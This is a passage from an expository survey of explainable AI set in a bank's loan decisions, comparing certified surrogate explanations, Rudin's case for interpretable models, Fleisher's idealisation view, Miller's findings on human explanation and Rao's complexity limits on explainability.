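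The surrogate $g$ is faithful to the model $f$ at a point $x$ if $|f(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon$, where the user chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$. The purity of a box is the share of its volume in which the surrogate is faithful. Havasi and colleagues require a purity of at least 99% with 99% confidence. Their method only requires running $f$ and $g$.

A larger box is more useful, but finding the largest one takes too long. Havasi and colleagues prove that with $D$ features, the number of model runs needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the number of ways of choosing half of the features. That is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore settles for a large box and builds it up from single features:

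1. Vary one feature at a time, with all the others fixed at the applicant's values, and find an interval in which the surrogate is faithful.
2. Merge the features into larger groups, adding one feature at a time. Search for each new box only within the limits already found.
3. For each group, draw random points until 100 of them (in the main experiments) are faithful. Then look for the box around the applicant that contains as many faithful points as possible and no unfaithful ones.
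4. Test this box on new random points. If even one is unfaithful, add it to the known unfaithful points and return to the search in step 3.

The test in step 4 uses the reasoning from the previous section. If less than 99% of a box were faithful, the probability that 459 random points would all pass would be less than 1%. The algorithm runs many tests, and each could pass by luck, so it uses stricter levels to keep the total probability of error below 1%. The box must be built up gradually because random points are very sparse when many features vary at once. A box drawn around the faithful points in a single step would include large unfaithful areas that contained no samples, and its purity would be close to zero.

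Havasi and colleagues first tested whether the boxes can reveal a misleading explanation. They took linear surrogates that gave zero weight to an important feature and compared each with two models, one that ignored the feature and one that used it. On all five datasets, the box was long along that feature when the model ignored it and much shorter when the model used it. They had kept only test cases in which the feature mattered over a substantial part of its range, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a misleading explanation when the local effect is large. One box was short even though the model ignored the feature, because the algorithm can miss the largest box. A short box is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove the explanation false.

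They also compared the boxes with two simpler regions, a ball around the case and a box that grows greedily from a small start. On breast cancer data with 30 features, their box was about fifteen orders of magnitude larger in volume than the greedy one, so each side was about three times as long on average. Finding their box took 245,000 model runs, compared with 1.7 million for the greedy box and 67,000 for the ball. On artificial data with ten features, the ball around a case contained 0.5% of the cases in the same cluster and the greedy box contained 14%. Their box contained 53%, which still left almost half of the cluster without a guarantee.

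The main limitation of purity is that it measures volume, so it treats every point in the box as equally likely, while real applicants cluster. If a fifth of the actual applicants in a box fall within the 1% of its volume where the surrogate disagrees with the model, the officer will be misinformed about that fifth even though the guarantee is true. Purity was usually around 99.99% in the experiments, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. A bank could reduce the risk by also applying the sampling bound to real applicants drawn from inside the box.

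### Searching for the worst point

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, aim for a stricter property with weaker assurance. They want fidelity, measured at each input as $1 - |f(x) - g(x)|$, to meet a threshold at every point in the region. The threshold in their main experiments is 0.75. The region is a cube centred on the case, with the same half-width $w$ for every feature. Unlike a box with separate limits for each feature, the cube has to stay small in all directions if the explanation fails quickly in one.

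Their algorithm, Ecertify, starts with a cube of some size and samples points in it. If no point falls below the threshold, it certifies the cube and tries a larger one, typically twice as wide. If any point does, it tries a width between the largest certified cube and the one that failed. It samples only the part of the new cube outside the certified one, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds (ten in the experiments).

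The simplest way to sample is uniformly. An adaptive alternative scatters starting points and draws a few samples around each. It then drops the half with the best fidelity nearby and samples more around the others. It repeats these steps until only one starting point is left or it finds a violation. Uniform sampling was enough for up to about 100 features, and the adaptive method did best with tens of thousands.

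Let $m$ be the true lowest fidelity in the region and $\hat{m}$ the lowest that the algorithm has found. For $Q$ uniform samples in a region, the guarantee is

$$P(\hat{m} - m \le \epsilon) \;\ge\; 1 - e^{-Q\,F(m+\epsilon)}$$

Here $F(m+\epsilon)$ is the share of the region's volume in which fidelity is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. The formula bounds the chance that all $Q$ samples miss this part of the region. If it takes up 0.1% of the region, the chance that 10,000 samples all miss it is less than one in 20,000. If it takes up 0.001%, the upper bound on that chance rises to about 90%.

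The formula is a theorem, but users can only estimate the probability it gives because $F$ is unknown. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate $F$ from the sampled fidelities and replace the unknown $m$ with either $\hat{m}$ or the threshold. Using the threshold is conservative only if the region meets it, which is what the procedure is supposed to establish. If the sample misses a small patch of low fidelity, the estimated probability of missing one will also be low.

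If we already know a limit $L$ on how fast the model's output can change with its input, we can get a firmer guarantee without querying the model. A linear explanation with weights $\alpha$ that matches the model exactly at the case stays within a tolerance $\bar\theta$ of the model's output at every point no further from the case than $\bar\theta / (\lVert\alpha\rVert + L)$. This guarantee doesn't apply to the officer's model, because the output of a tree ensemble jumps at its thresholds and no such limit exists.

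Using too few samples can make the certified region too large. In a test on an artificial model with ten features, where the correct half-width was known to be 0.1, the adaptive method reported 0.142 on average with 10 queries per region and 0.1 with 10,000. An intermediate method, which samples around scattered points without the adaptive selection, still reported 0.117 with 10,000. Overestimating the region is the dangerous kind of error because it extends the certificate to cases where the explanation fails.

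Dhurandhar and colleagues also certified LIME and SHAP explanations of a boosted-tree model trained on credit data from FICO. LIME's regions were usually larger. For one applicant, LIME's explanation had a fidelity of 0.87 and remained acceptable over a wide region, while SHAP's matched the model at that point but did not extend as far. For another, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even for the applicant it was explaining, so it received no region. A bank could reasonably choose SHAP for an exact account of one decision and LIME for an explanation it can reuse.

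Reusing explanations within their regions saved about 80% of the model runs that LIME would normally need. But in this test an applicant counted as covered if the 60% of her features that LIME ranked highest were within the limits, so some explanations were reused outside the certified cubes. New explanations for applicants inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for applicants outside it. Overlap was higher inside, as expected, but the difference is modest, so the edge of a region does not mark a sharp change in how the model decides.

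### Surrogates built with a bound

The two methods from 2024 take a finished surrogate and find where it agrees with the model. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026), which extends a 2025 paper, instead builds a surrogate with a bound on its error, again using only queries to the model. The surrogate is a weighted sum of at most $k$ yes-or-no conditions, and it must reproduce the model's output exactly for the applicant in question. In the paper's example, a customer has an interest rate of 8%, to which her low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and her short credit history +11.

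The bound concerns the cases that the surrogate cannot distinguish from the applicant because it assigns them the same value. If the model treats them very differently, the explanation leaves out something important. Koriche and colleagues call the average difference in the model's output the relevance error. They prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \;\le\; (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}$$

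where the fidelity error is the surrogate's average error on randomly altered copies of the application, and a larger $\sigma$ keeps the copies closer to the original. With $\sigma = 2$, each condition changes with a probability of about 12%, so 53% of the copies keep all of $k = 5$ chosen conditions. In the worst case all of the surrogate's errors fall on these copies, and the error among them is the average error divided by 0.53. A fidelity error of 2% then guarantees a relevance error of at most 3.8%. With $\sigma = 0$, each condition changes half the time and only one copy in 32 keeps all five, so the bound rises to 64%. The guarantee is therefore informative only close to the applicant.

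When the model is a neural network, finding the surrogate with the lowest relevance error is at least as hard as the NP-hard problems above, and probably harder. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error on a sample. An exact solver found the best fit and proved it optimal within seconds on small and medium datasets, but could not prove optimality on the largest ones. LIME systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the case it was explaining, and the new surrogates had consistently lower relevance error. The comparison somewhat favours the new surrogates, because their framework targets relevance error and LIME does not. The altered copies also change each condition independently, so many may describe impossible applicants, and the bound weights these the same as realistic ones.

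A certificate can also depend on how closely new cases resemble old ones. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes certifying an explanation's faithfulness with conformal methods, which use past cases to calibrate a limit for new ones. These methods require no assumptions about the shape of the data, but the new cases must come from the same mix as the old ones or differ from it by a bounded amount. Far outside that range, no certificate can hold, and the system abstains. If an officer receives no certified explanation for an unusual applicant, she at least knows she has to review the file without one.

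These query-based methods require running the model many times on chosen inputs, but applicants usually see only their own decisions and the accompanying explanations. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what applicants could learn if they, or an auditor, pooled this information and checked it for consistency. They prove that the number of queries needed can be impractically large, especially when there are many features, and that it depends on how local the explanations are. An explanation that covers only a tiny region leaves few other cases to check it against. They conclude that in complex settings with many features, people who receive only a decision and an explanation may have no way to verify that the provider did not make the explanation up.

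## Two rival positions: interpretable models instead of surrogates, and simplification judged by use

Proofs about a surrogate assume that the bank needs a model nobody can read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the bank should instead use a model its officers can read directly. Other critics dispute the demand for proof. They see an explanation as a tool and would accept a simplified one if it helps the officer understand what the model does.

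### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes that explanations "must be wrong." If a surrogate agreed with the model on every input, the bank could use it instead of the model. A surrogate that disagrees on some inputs misdescribes the model there, and the officer usually cannot tell which inputs those are. With 90% fidelity, it is wrong about the model's decision for one applicant in ten. Rudin concludes that the officer cannot then trust the explanation or the model behind it.

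She is right about exact global surrogates, since a bank that can convert its forest into a single tree with the same outputs has little reason to keep the forest. But the dilemma does not cover every kind of explanation. For example, a proof might show that the model denies every applicant who has debts above 40% of income and has spent less than two years in their job. Such an explanation can be exactly true of the model, but it cannot replace the model because it does not give the output for any other applicant.

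Rudin would object to a surrogate even if its outputs matched the original model's. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A linear model that cannot reproduce a curved effect of age may use race to make up the difference. She says only that COMPAS might not depend on race beyond these correlations, and outsiders cannot check while the formula is secret.

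Secrecy also makes the score harder to use. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, so if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge could see the omission by reading the formula, but not from an abductive explanation, which covers only one decision.

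### Why a simple model may be accurate enough

The case for interpretable models depends on their accuracy. Rudin's main exhibit is a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.

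For everyone else the list predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took less than a minute to find the best possible list by this measure and prove it optimal.

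The comparison shows that a secret score has no advantage over three public rules, but not that three rules can match a complex model trained on data. This is because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read its formula if the company published it. A 2018 competition on FICO credit data is closer to the loan officer's situation. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an interpretable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes with explanations.

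Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Let $f^*$ be the most accurate model anyone has found for a task. The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good:

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Vidal and Ferry trace the name's use in statistics to Leo Breiman in 2001. A finite dataset is often not enough to single out one model, so the set may be large. If its members also differ widely in their predictions, some are probably close to simpler functions that may be accurate enough to belong to the set too. Rudin presents this as a plausible theory, citing as evidence that very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data.

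Even if a simple model exists, finding it is computationally hard in the worst case. This is less of an obstacle now than when Rudin wrote. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2026 method for linear models with few features that runs on problems with thousands of examples and up to 100,000 candidate features.

Having many good models also creates a problem. Two models that are each right about 900 of 1,000 applicants can disagree about as many as 200 of them if their errors fall on different people. A bank that switches to an equally accurate simple model may therefore deny people whom the old one would have approved. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find easiest to interpret. But an applicant rejected by the chosen model may reasonably ask why the bank did not choose another.

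People who can read a model may also extract the wrong reasons from it. *No silver bullet* argues that explanations found by reading an interpretable model can contain any number of superfluous features. For example, Rudin's list predicts no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences. Someone reading down the list would check her age, sex and record against the three rules and cite all three facts. But her record already excludes the second and third rules, and either her age or her sex excludes the first. The abductive explanations are therefore {record, age} and {record, sex}. The redundancy is harmless with three rules, but a long path through a tree could mislead an officer about what mattered. Programs can efficiently compute explanations without superfluous features for decision trees and rule lists, so guarantees are most practical for the models Rudin recommends.

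### Faithful reasons from a secret model

Profit is the one obstacle to interpretable models that Rudin thinks only policy can overcome. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if it published three rules that predict just as well. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) look for a technical compromise that would let a lender use an interpretable model and give true reasons for its denials while keeping the model secret.

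Their method, Faithful Defense, applies to models made up of rules, where meeting any one rule leads to a denial. The lender could simply show each applicant the rule she met. But that would reveal how the model treats everyone who meets the rule, and a competitor could submit artificial applications until it had rebuilt the model. Zhong and colleagues therefore allow extra conditions. If $r$ is the set of conditions in a rule that the applicant meets, a faithful explanation is any set $e$ of conditions that are true of her and for which

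$$r \subseteq e$$

Suppose the rule is "income below \$5,000" and an applicant is 19. The lender may then give the reason "income below \$5,000 and aged 20 or under". If 200 past applicants met the rule and 15 of them were 20 or under, this reason reveals the model's decision for those 15 instead of all 200. The program searches for extra conditions that cover as few past applicants as possible within a length limit. When an earlier explanation already fits a new applicant, the program reuses it and reveals nothing further.

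Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets with simulated attackers, who could each submit 2,000 applications and train their own copy of the model on the results. On two of the datasets, the attackers' copies were usually less accurate than when the lender revealed the rules themselves. Sometimes the attackers learned hardly more than they would have from decisions alone. The benefit was less clear on the third dataset. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that no method can fully protect a model from someone who can make enough queries.

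They also checked whether applicants who fit an explanation for denial really were denied. The false positive rate was zero for Faithful Defense, as the definition ensures. For LIME, whose output they had to adapt into rules for the comparison, it was 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% on the three datasets.

These explanations are true, but they add conditions that a minimal explanation would leave out. The 19-year-old might conclude that she should apply again at 21, although her age made no difference. Zhong and colleagues point out that the lender could split the original rule into one for people up to 20 and one for older people without changing any decision, and the explanation would then be a complete rule of the model. They would also tell applicants that there may be other reasons. The two versions of the model are equivalent, but the applicant could still misread the explanation. A regulator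 might also doubt whether a condition added to hide the rule counts as a factor "actually considered", the phrase in the official US interpretation. The loan officer can avoid this problem because the bank can show its own staff the whole model.

### Images, lost accuracy and models already in use

Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or debt. For images, where no single pixel means much, she describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. These similarities determine the output, so they are the actual reasons for it. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. But the network also learns how to measure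 similarity, and a person cannot read off why it rates two heads as similar.

Rudin gives no comparable example for language. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that many developers see a significant accuracy advantage for deep networks in translation, visual recognition and games. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader objection that interpretable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. It also reports the view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if nobody can follow its reasoning.

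*Stop comparing spells*, which defends mechanistic reasoning in medicine, illustrates the dilemma with invented numbers. One model uses five physiological measurements and detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests. Another uses hundreds of variables in combinations that are hard to interpret and detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have a cardiac arrest, the second model would detect 100 more. The article replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may be true, and a fair comparison would also have to count false alarms. But if the gap remained after a serious attempt to close it, the hospital would have to decide how many missed cases to accept in exchange for a model it can interpret. One of Rudin's policy proposals would at least show the size of the gap, by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable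 models are on the same task.

Many institutions already use black boxes. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* lists the massive investment in them among the reasons companies market explanations instead of interpretable models. Past spending does not justify keeping a worse model, but it does mean that replacement takes time. A new model also cannot be used to explain the old one's decisions. If the old model turned an applicant down last year, the reasons she is given have to come from that model, especially since an equally accurate replacement might have approved her.

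A hybrid would let a bank replace part of a black box with readable rules, which decide the cases they cover and leave the rest to the black box. If the rules cover 70% of applications and are one percentage point less accurate on them than the black box, overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points. For those applications the rules are the actual reasons, so there is no fidelity to measure. A hybrid makes Rudin's proposal easier to adopt, but the bank still needs explanations for the other 30%, which are probably the less clear-cut cases, where the officer most needs to know why the model decided as it did.

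### Explanations as idealisations

The second rival position starts from what an explanation is for. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024), the philosopher Carl Hempel treated scientific explanation as logical deduction and left comprehension out of his theory. Abductive explanations fit this view well, since the output follows from the fixed features whether or not anyone finds the explanation enlightening. Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, instead puts understanding first. A person understands why something happened if she grasps information about its causes and can use it. For example, a loan officer who understood a denial could say what would have happened if the applicant's debts had been lower.

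Fleisher defends methods such as LIME against the charge that they produce mere rationalisations. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who warn that such methods leave people with "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they understand the model better. He restates the charge in its strongest form:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the model.
2. The surrogate does not always agree with the model.
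3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It would follow that surrogates do not provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both features too. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up almost no space and did not attract each other, which is not true of any real gas. The van der Waals equation corrects for these effects and is more accurate, but students still learn something true about gases from the simpler law. Another of his examples is a model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, because this makes it easier to see how returning favours benefits the bats in the long run.

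These falsehoods are idealisations, and Fleisher describes three benefits that help distinguish them from plain errors. They make the model simple enough to understand. They show what makes no important difference, as the gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. They also leave out some real causes so that people can concentrate on those that interest them. He finds all three benefits in LIME, which replaces a complicated function with a weighted sum, gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and considers only small changes to the application, the kind an applicant is more likely to be able to make.

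The analogy is weakest for the zeros. Flagging works because a competent user of the gas law knows that molecules attract each other and takes the zero as a signal that she can ignore the attraction. A loan officer who sees a weight of zero next to "postcode" doesn't know whether the model uses the postcode, so she will probably take the zero literally. If the model does use it, the explanation has misled her about what she most needed to check.

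Physicists also know where the gas law breaks down. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare surrogates to scientific models too, but are more sceptical. They object that researchers generally avoid testing these approximations or establishing where they apply, and that local ones may give false assurance. Fleisher agrees that we should trust surrogates, like other scientific models, only if they fit the evidence and predict well. He concedes that LIME and SHAP often identify different features as most important, and that successful uses may be rare now. But he claims that nothing in principle rules out understanding a model through surrogates. The boxes and cubes in which a surrogate provably tracks the model could show where the approximation holds, so his defence gives a reason to want such guarantees.

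*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) borrows a stricter standard from the philosophy of science. A surrogate must reproduce every model output observed so far, but it needs no guarantee for unobserved outputs. This standard would rule out a surrogate with 95% fidelity on known cases. But it would give the officer little assurance about the next applicant, because the sampling bound does not hold for cases used to fit the surrogate.

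### What people want to know

If an explanation is a tool, it should answer the questions its users ask. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) expresses this idea mathematically. One first chooses a set of questions about the model and a distribution $\mu$ that says how much each question matters. If $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives to question $q$, $a(q)$ is the correct answer and $D$ measures the difference between them, a good explanation has a low value of

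$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\,[D(S_e(q), a(q))]$$

The officer might care most about whether the model would approve the loan if she removed the repaid car loan from the file. Ordinary fidelity does not test this, because it is measured on unaltered applications. Under the definition, an explanation is still judged by whether its answers are correct, but the user decides which errors matter.

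In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveys more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, on how people explain things to each other. He criticises AI researchers for relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although people who understand a model well are poor judges of what helps everyone else.

One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, usually with a particular alternative in mind. The officer may wonder why the model denied this applicant and approved her colleague, who earns the same. The formal definition of a contrastive explanation leaves out the particular alternative, because it covers only which features could change the output. The four-feature loan model has four such explanations, but if the colleague differs only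 in having low debts and no existing loan, just one of them answers the officer's question.

People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They settle for one or two causes, and cognitive biases influence which ones they choose. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than statistical generalisations, and that an explanation is part of a conversation, so a good one takes account of what the listener already believes. These findings help to explain why a proof with ten features might be useless to an officer. However, if debts and job tenure are jointly sufficient for a denial, an explanation shortened to debts alone gives a real part of the reason but no longer a sufficient one.

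### Trust that an explanation has not earned

The main objection to judging explanations by use is that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A designer who followed Miller's findings carelessly could give the officer a single familiar cause, such as high debts, when the model had relied on the postcode. The officer would then have less reason to look further than if she had received no explanation.

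Rudin gives an example of an explanation that is uninformative rather than false. Heat maps show which parts of an image a network relied on. For a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might think the network had recognised the dog for good reasons. Researchers have also shown that post-hoc explanations can be deliberately manipulated, a risk Vidal and Ferry note in their survey.

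Defenders of simplification can reply that they judge explanations by the decisions people make with them, not by how satisfied people feel. If officers given the false explanation miss more wrong denials, the explanation fails their test. This is a good answer when experimenters know which denials are wrong and include enough of them. But a rare error may never appear in the experiment, and an explanation that improves decisions on average could still hide it. Experiments on trust and accuracy can therefore reveal harmful explanations, but they cannot replace a check on whether an explanation is true.

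An explanation given to an applicant must be more than useful. Fleisher himself says that a justification for denying someone a loan must give the actual reason for the decision. His defence of idealisation is therefore easier to apply to an analyst exploring a model than to a bank that owes an applicant its reasons.

### Where the positions make different predictions

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that mathematics or experiments can address:

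- **Can an explanation be both short and exact?** Supporters of guarantees need this to be possible often enough to matter. If exact explanations are usually too long to read, Rudin has a stronger case for replacing the model, and Fleisher has one for tolerating some error.
- **How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?** Rudin expects little or no loss in most high-stakes tasks. A large gap that persists after serious work on the interpretable model would count against her, especially for images and language.
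- **Can verifiers handle large neural networks and language models?** If they cannot, guarantees will be available mainly for models that are already fairly simple.
- **Do people understand formally correct explanations?** A proof does not help an officer who mistakes one sufficient reason for the only reason.
- **Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?** The third position depends on this most directly. The same evidence matters to Rudin, since being able to read a model does not ensure that an officer will notice its mistakes.

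## Can an explanation be both simple and exact?

If exact explanations are always too long to read, the officer has to choose between an explanation that is partly false and one she cannot follow. Rao (2025) claims to prove something close to this in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, human-readable explanations and negligible error. His central theorem is correct, but it implies much less about a bank's loan model than this conclusion suggests.

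### Simplicity as program length

To compare trees, networks and formulas on one scale, Rao measures each function $g$ by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(g)$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the output of $g$ for every input. The choice of programming language changes $K(g)$ by at most a constant, because a program can include a translator from one language to another.

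Suppose people can understand explanations with a complexity of at most $k$. The least error that such an explanation can achieve is

$$\varepsilon_f(k) = \inf_{g:\,K(g) \le k} \mathcal{E}(f, g)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is either the average disagreement between $f$ and $g$ or the largest disagreement on any input. Conversely, $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the lowest complexity that keeps the error at or below $\delta$. A regulator who demands a complexity of at most $k$ and an error of at most $\delta$ is asking for the impossible whenever $k < \kappa_f(\delta)$.

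The complexity gap theorem states that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then $g$ disagrees with $f$ on at least one input. If $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, they would be the same function. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption. An exact surrogate is therefore exactly as complex as the model, or $\kappa_f(0) = K(f)$.

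### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that a simpler surrogate is wrong somewhere, but not how often or about whom. Take a model with forty yes-or-no fields, which allow about 1.1 trillion different applications. Suppose it follows a list of three rules, with 1,000 arbitrary exceptions. Each exception takes up to forty bits to write down, so the model's shortest program could be tens of thousands of bits longer than the list. Yet the list, used as a surrogate, disagrees with the model on fewer than one possible application in a billion. The theorem does not distinguish this list from a surrogate that is wrong half the time. The officer also cannot learn from it whether the 1,000 exceptions are applications the bank will never receive or the next 1,000 it will receive.

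Rao's one result about how often a surrogate fails concerns functions that assign "yes" or "no" to every input at random. He claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This cannot be right as stated, since a program could store 60% of the table, answer "no" for the rest and be wrong on only about 20% of the inputs. His proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. But a random function has no regularities that would make a shorter description possible, and a loan model is useful only because it has learned some.

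A large model can have a short description. The theorem compares the surrogate with the shortest program for the model, which may be much shorter than the file on the bank's server. Some exact born-again trees have fewer leaves than the forests they replace. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the tree and the forest are the same function. If rerunning a network's training reproduces it exactly, its complexity can't be much greater than the combined length of its training code, training data and random seed, even if it has billions of weights.

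No program can compute $K(f)$ for every model, as Rao acknowledges. Any program for $f$ gives an upper limit on $K(f)$, but a regulator would need a lower limit to show that a demand is impossible. His practical estimates, such as $|T|\log|T|$ for a tree with $|T|$ nodes, are also upper limits.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from program length to human understanding. Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function. But a short program can scramble its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can predict the output, which is how encryption works. A list of thousands of unrelated prices has a very long description, yet anyone can look up a price in it. The officer's task is often similar to looking up a price, since she reviews one application at a time.

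### Smooth functions and the three-way conflict

Rao also gives a bound for smooth models. Let the model have $d$ features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then

$$\kappa_f(\delta) = O\!\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^{d} \log\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

The proof divides each feature's range into $m$ intervals, which gives $m^d$ small cubes, and stores one output value per cube. Every point in a cube is within $\sqrt{d}/(2m)$ of its centre, so the error is at most $L\sqrt{d}/(2m)$. With $L = 1$ and a tolerance of $\delta = 0.1$, a model with two features needs 8 intervals per feature and 64 cubes, while one with forty features needs 32 intervals per feature and about $10^{60}$ cubes. For a fixed number of features, the number of cubes grows only polynomially in $1/\delta$, but with forty features, halving the tolerance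 still multiplies it by about a trillion.

This is an upper limit based on the length of one crude kind of explanation, and a better one may be far shorter. For example, a weighted sum of forty features is smooth and takes only forty-one numbers to write down. Rao also gives a lower limit on complexity, but it grows only in proportion to $d$. As stated, the lower limit also fails for a model that gives everyone the same output, because a very short program matches such a model exactly.

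A different argument shows that some smooth models have no short surrogate accurate to within 0.1. If the forty-feature space is divided into $4^{40}$ cubes, a model can have a bump in each one, pointing either up or down. With $L = 1$, the bumps can be $1/8$ high. Two models whose bumps differ in one cube are $1/4$ apart there, so no surrogate can be within 0.1 of both. Each of the $2^{4^{40}}$ possible models therefore needs its own surrogate, and most of these surrogates must be about $4^{40}$ (roughly $10^{24}$) bits long. Shorter surrogates may be possible for real data. Rao shows that if inputs with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the bound is 10 instead of 1,000.

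He also argues that local explanations can be much simpler than global ones. Within a distance of $\delta/L$ from an applicant, a single number is enough: the model's output for her. For a larger neighbourhood of radius $r$, he claims that the complexity grows only with $\log(Lr/\delta)$. The proof divides the neighbourhood into small regions with one value each, but it doesn't count the storage those values need. Still, a local explanation never needs to be more complex than a global one with the same tolerance, because the global one also works locally. How much simpler it can be depends on the model.

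The claim about regulation has a similar gap. If the model's complexity exceeds what people can grasp, the theorem guarantees some error, and Rao says this error becomes non-negligible as the difference grows. But the bound he relies on is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one, which does not depend on $K(f)$ or $k$, so it cannot grow with their difference. For yes-or-no decisions, a single disagreement in a trillion inputs is enough to make the largest error 1. For outputs on a continuous scale, the bound is zero.

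If models may be arbitrarily complex and no error is acceptable, some models will have no surrogate that people can read. Rao sensibly recommends that regulators state how much complexity and how much error they will accept instead of demanding "full explainability". His three options are to restrict the complexity of models, to tolerate error, or to give up on human-readable explanations. Rudin would choose the first and deny that it makes models much less accurate.

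All of this concerns surrogates that give an output for every possible applicant. Neither it nor Rudin's dilemma rules out a short and exact explanation of a single decision, however complex the model is.

### How long exact reasons can be

Abductive explanations are exact, but they can be long. Suppose a model with forty yes-or-no fields denies applicants who are behind on a loan and approves everyone else. It also approves the 39 possible applicants who are behind on a loan but differ from one particular denied applicant in exactly one other field. The only abductive explanation for that applicant's denial lists all forty fields, because changing any one of them would lead to an approval. Yet the model denies all but 39 of the roughly 550 billion possible applicants who are behind on a loan. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) point out in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*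 that such examples are easy to construct.

Koriche and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people could hold about seven separate items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five that interact. Explanations can exceed these limits even when the model is a decision tree, according to *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022). The number of values per feature also matters, because three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, while three features with ten values each have a thousand.

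### Giving up some certainty

A probabilistic abductive explanation lets the officer fix fewer features if she accepts that the output may occasionally differ. For a threshold $T$, the set $S$ must satisfy

$$\Pr_x\,[\,f(x) = f(v) \mid x_S = v_S\,] \;\ge\; T$$

and no smaller set inside $S$ may do so. With $T = 1$ this is an ordinary abductive explanation. Most of the work on these explanations treats all possible inputs as equally likely, so the probability is simply a share of possible applicants.

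A small example in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) can be adapted into a loan model with three fields. Employment has four values (employee, self-employed, retired, student), debt has five bands, and repayment history has four grades, where 1 is the best. The model denies students in debt bands 4 and 5. It also denies everyone else with debt in band 2 or higher and a history worse than grade 1. There are $4 \times 5 \times 4 = 80$ possible applicants. An employee in debt band 3 with a grade 4 history applies, and the model denies her.

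| Facts fixed at her values | Possible applicants who share them | Denied | Share denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Employment and history | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Employment and debt | 4 | 3 | 75% |
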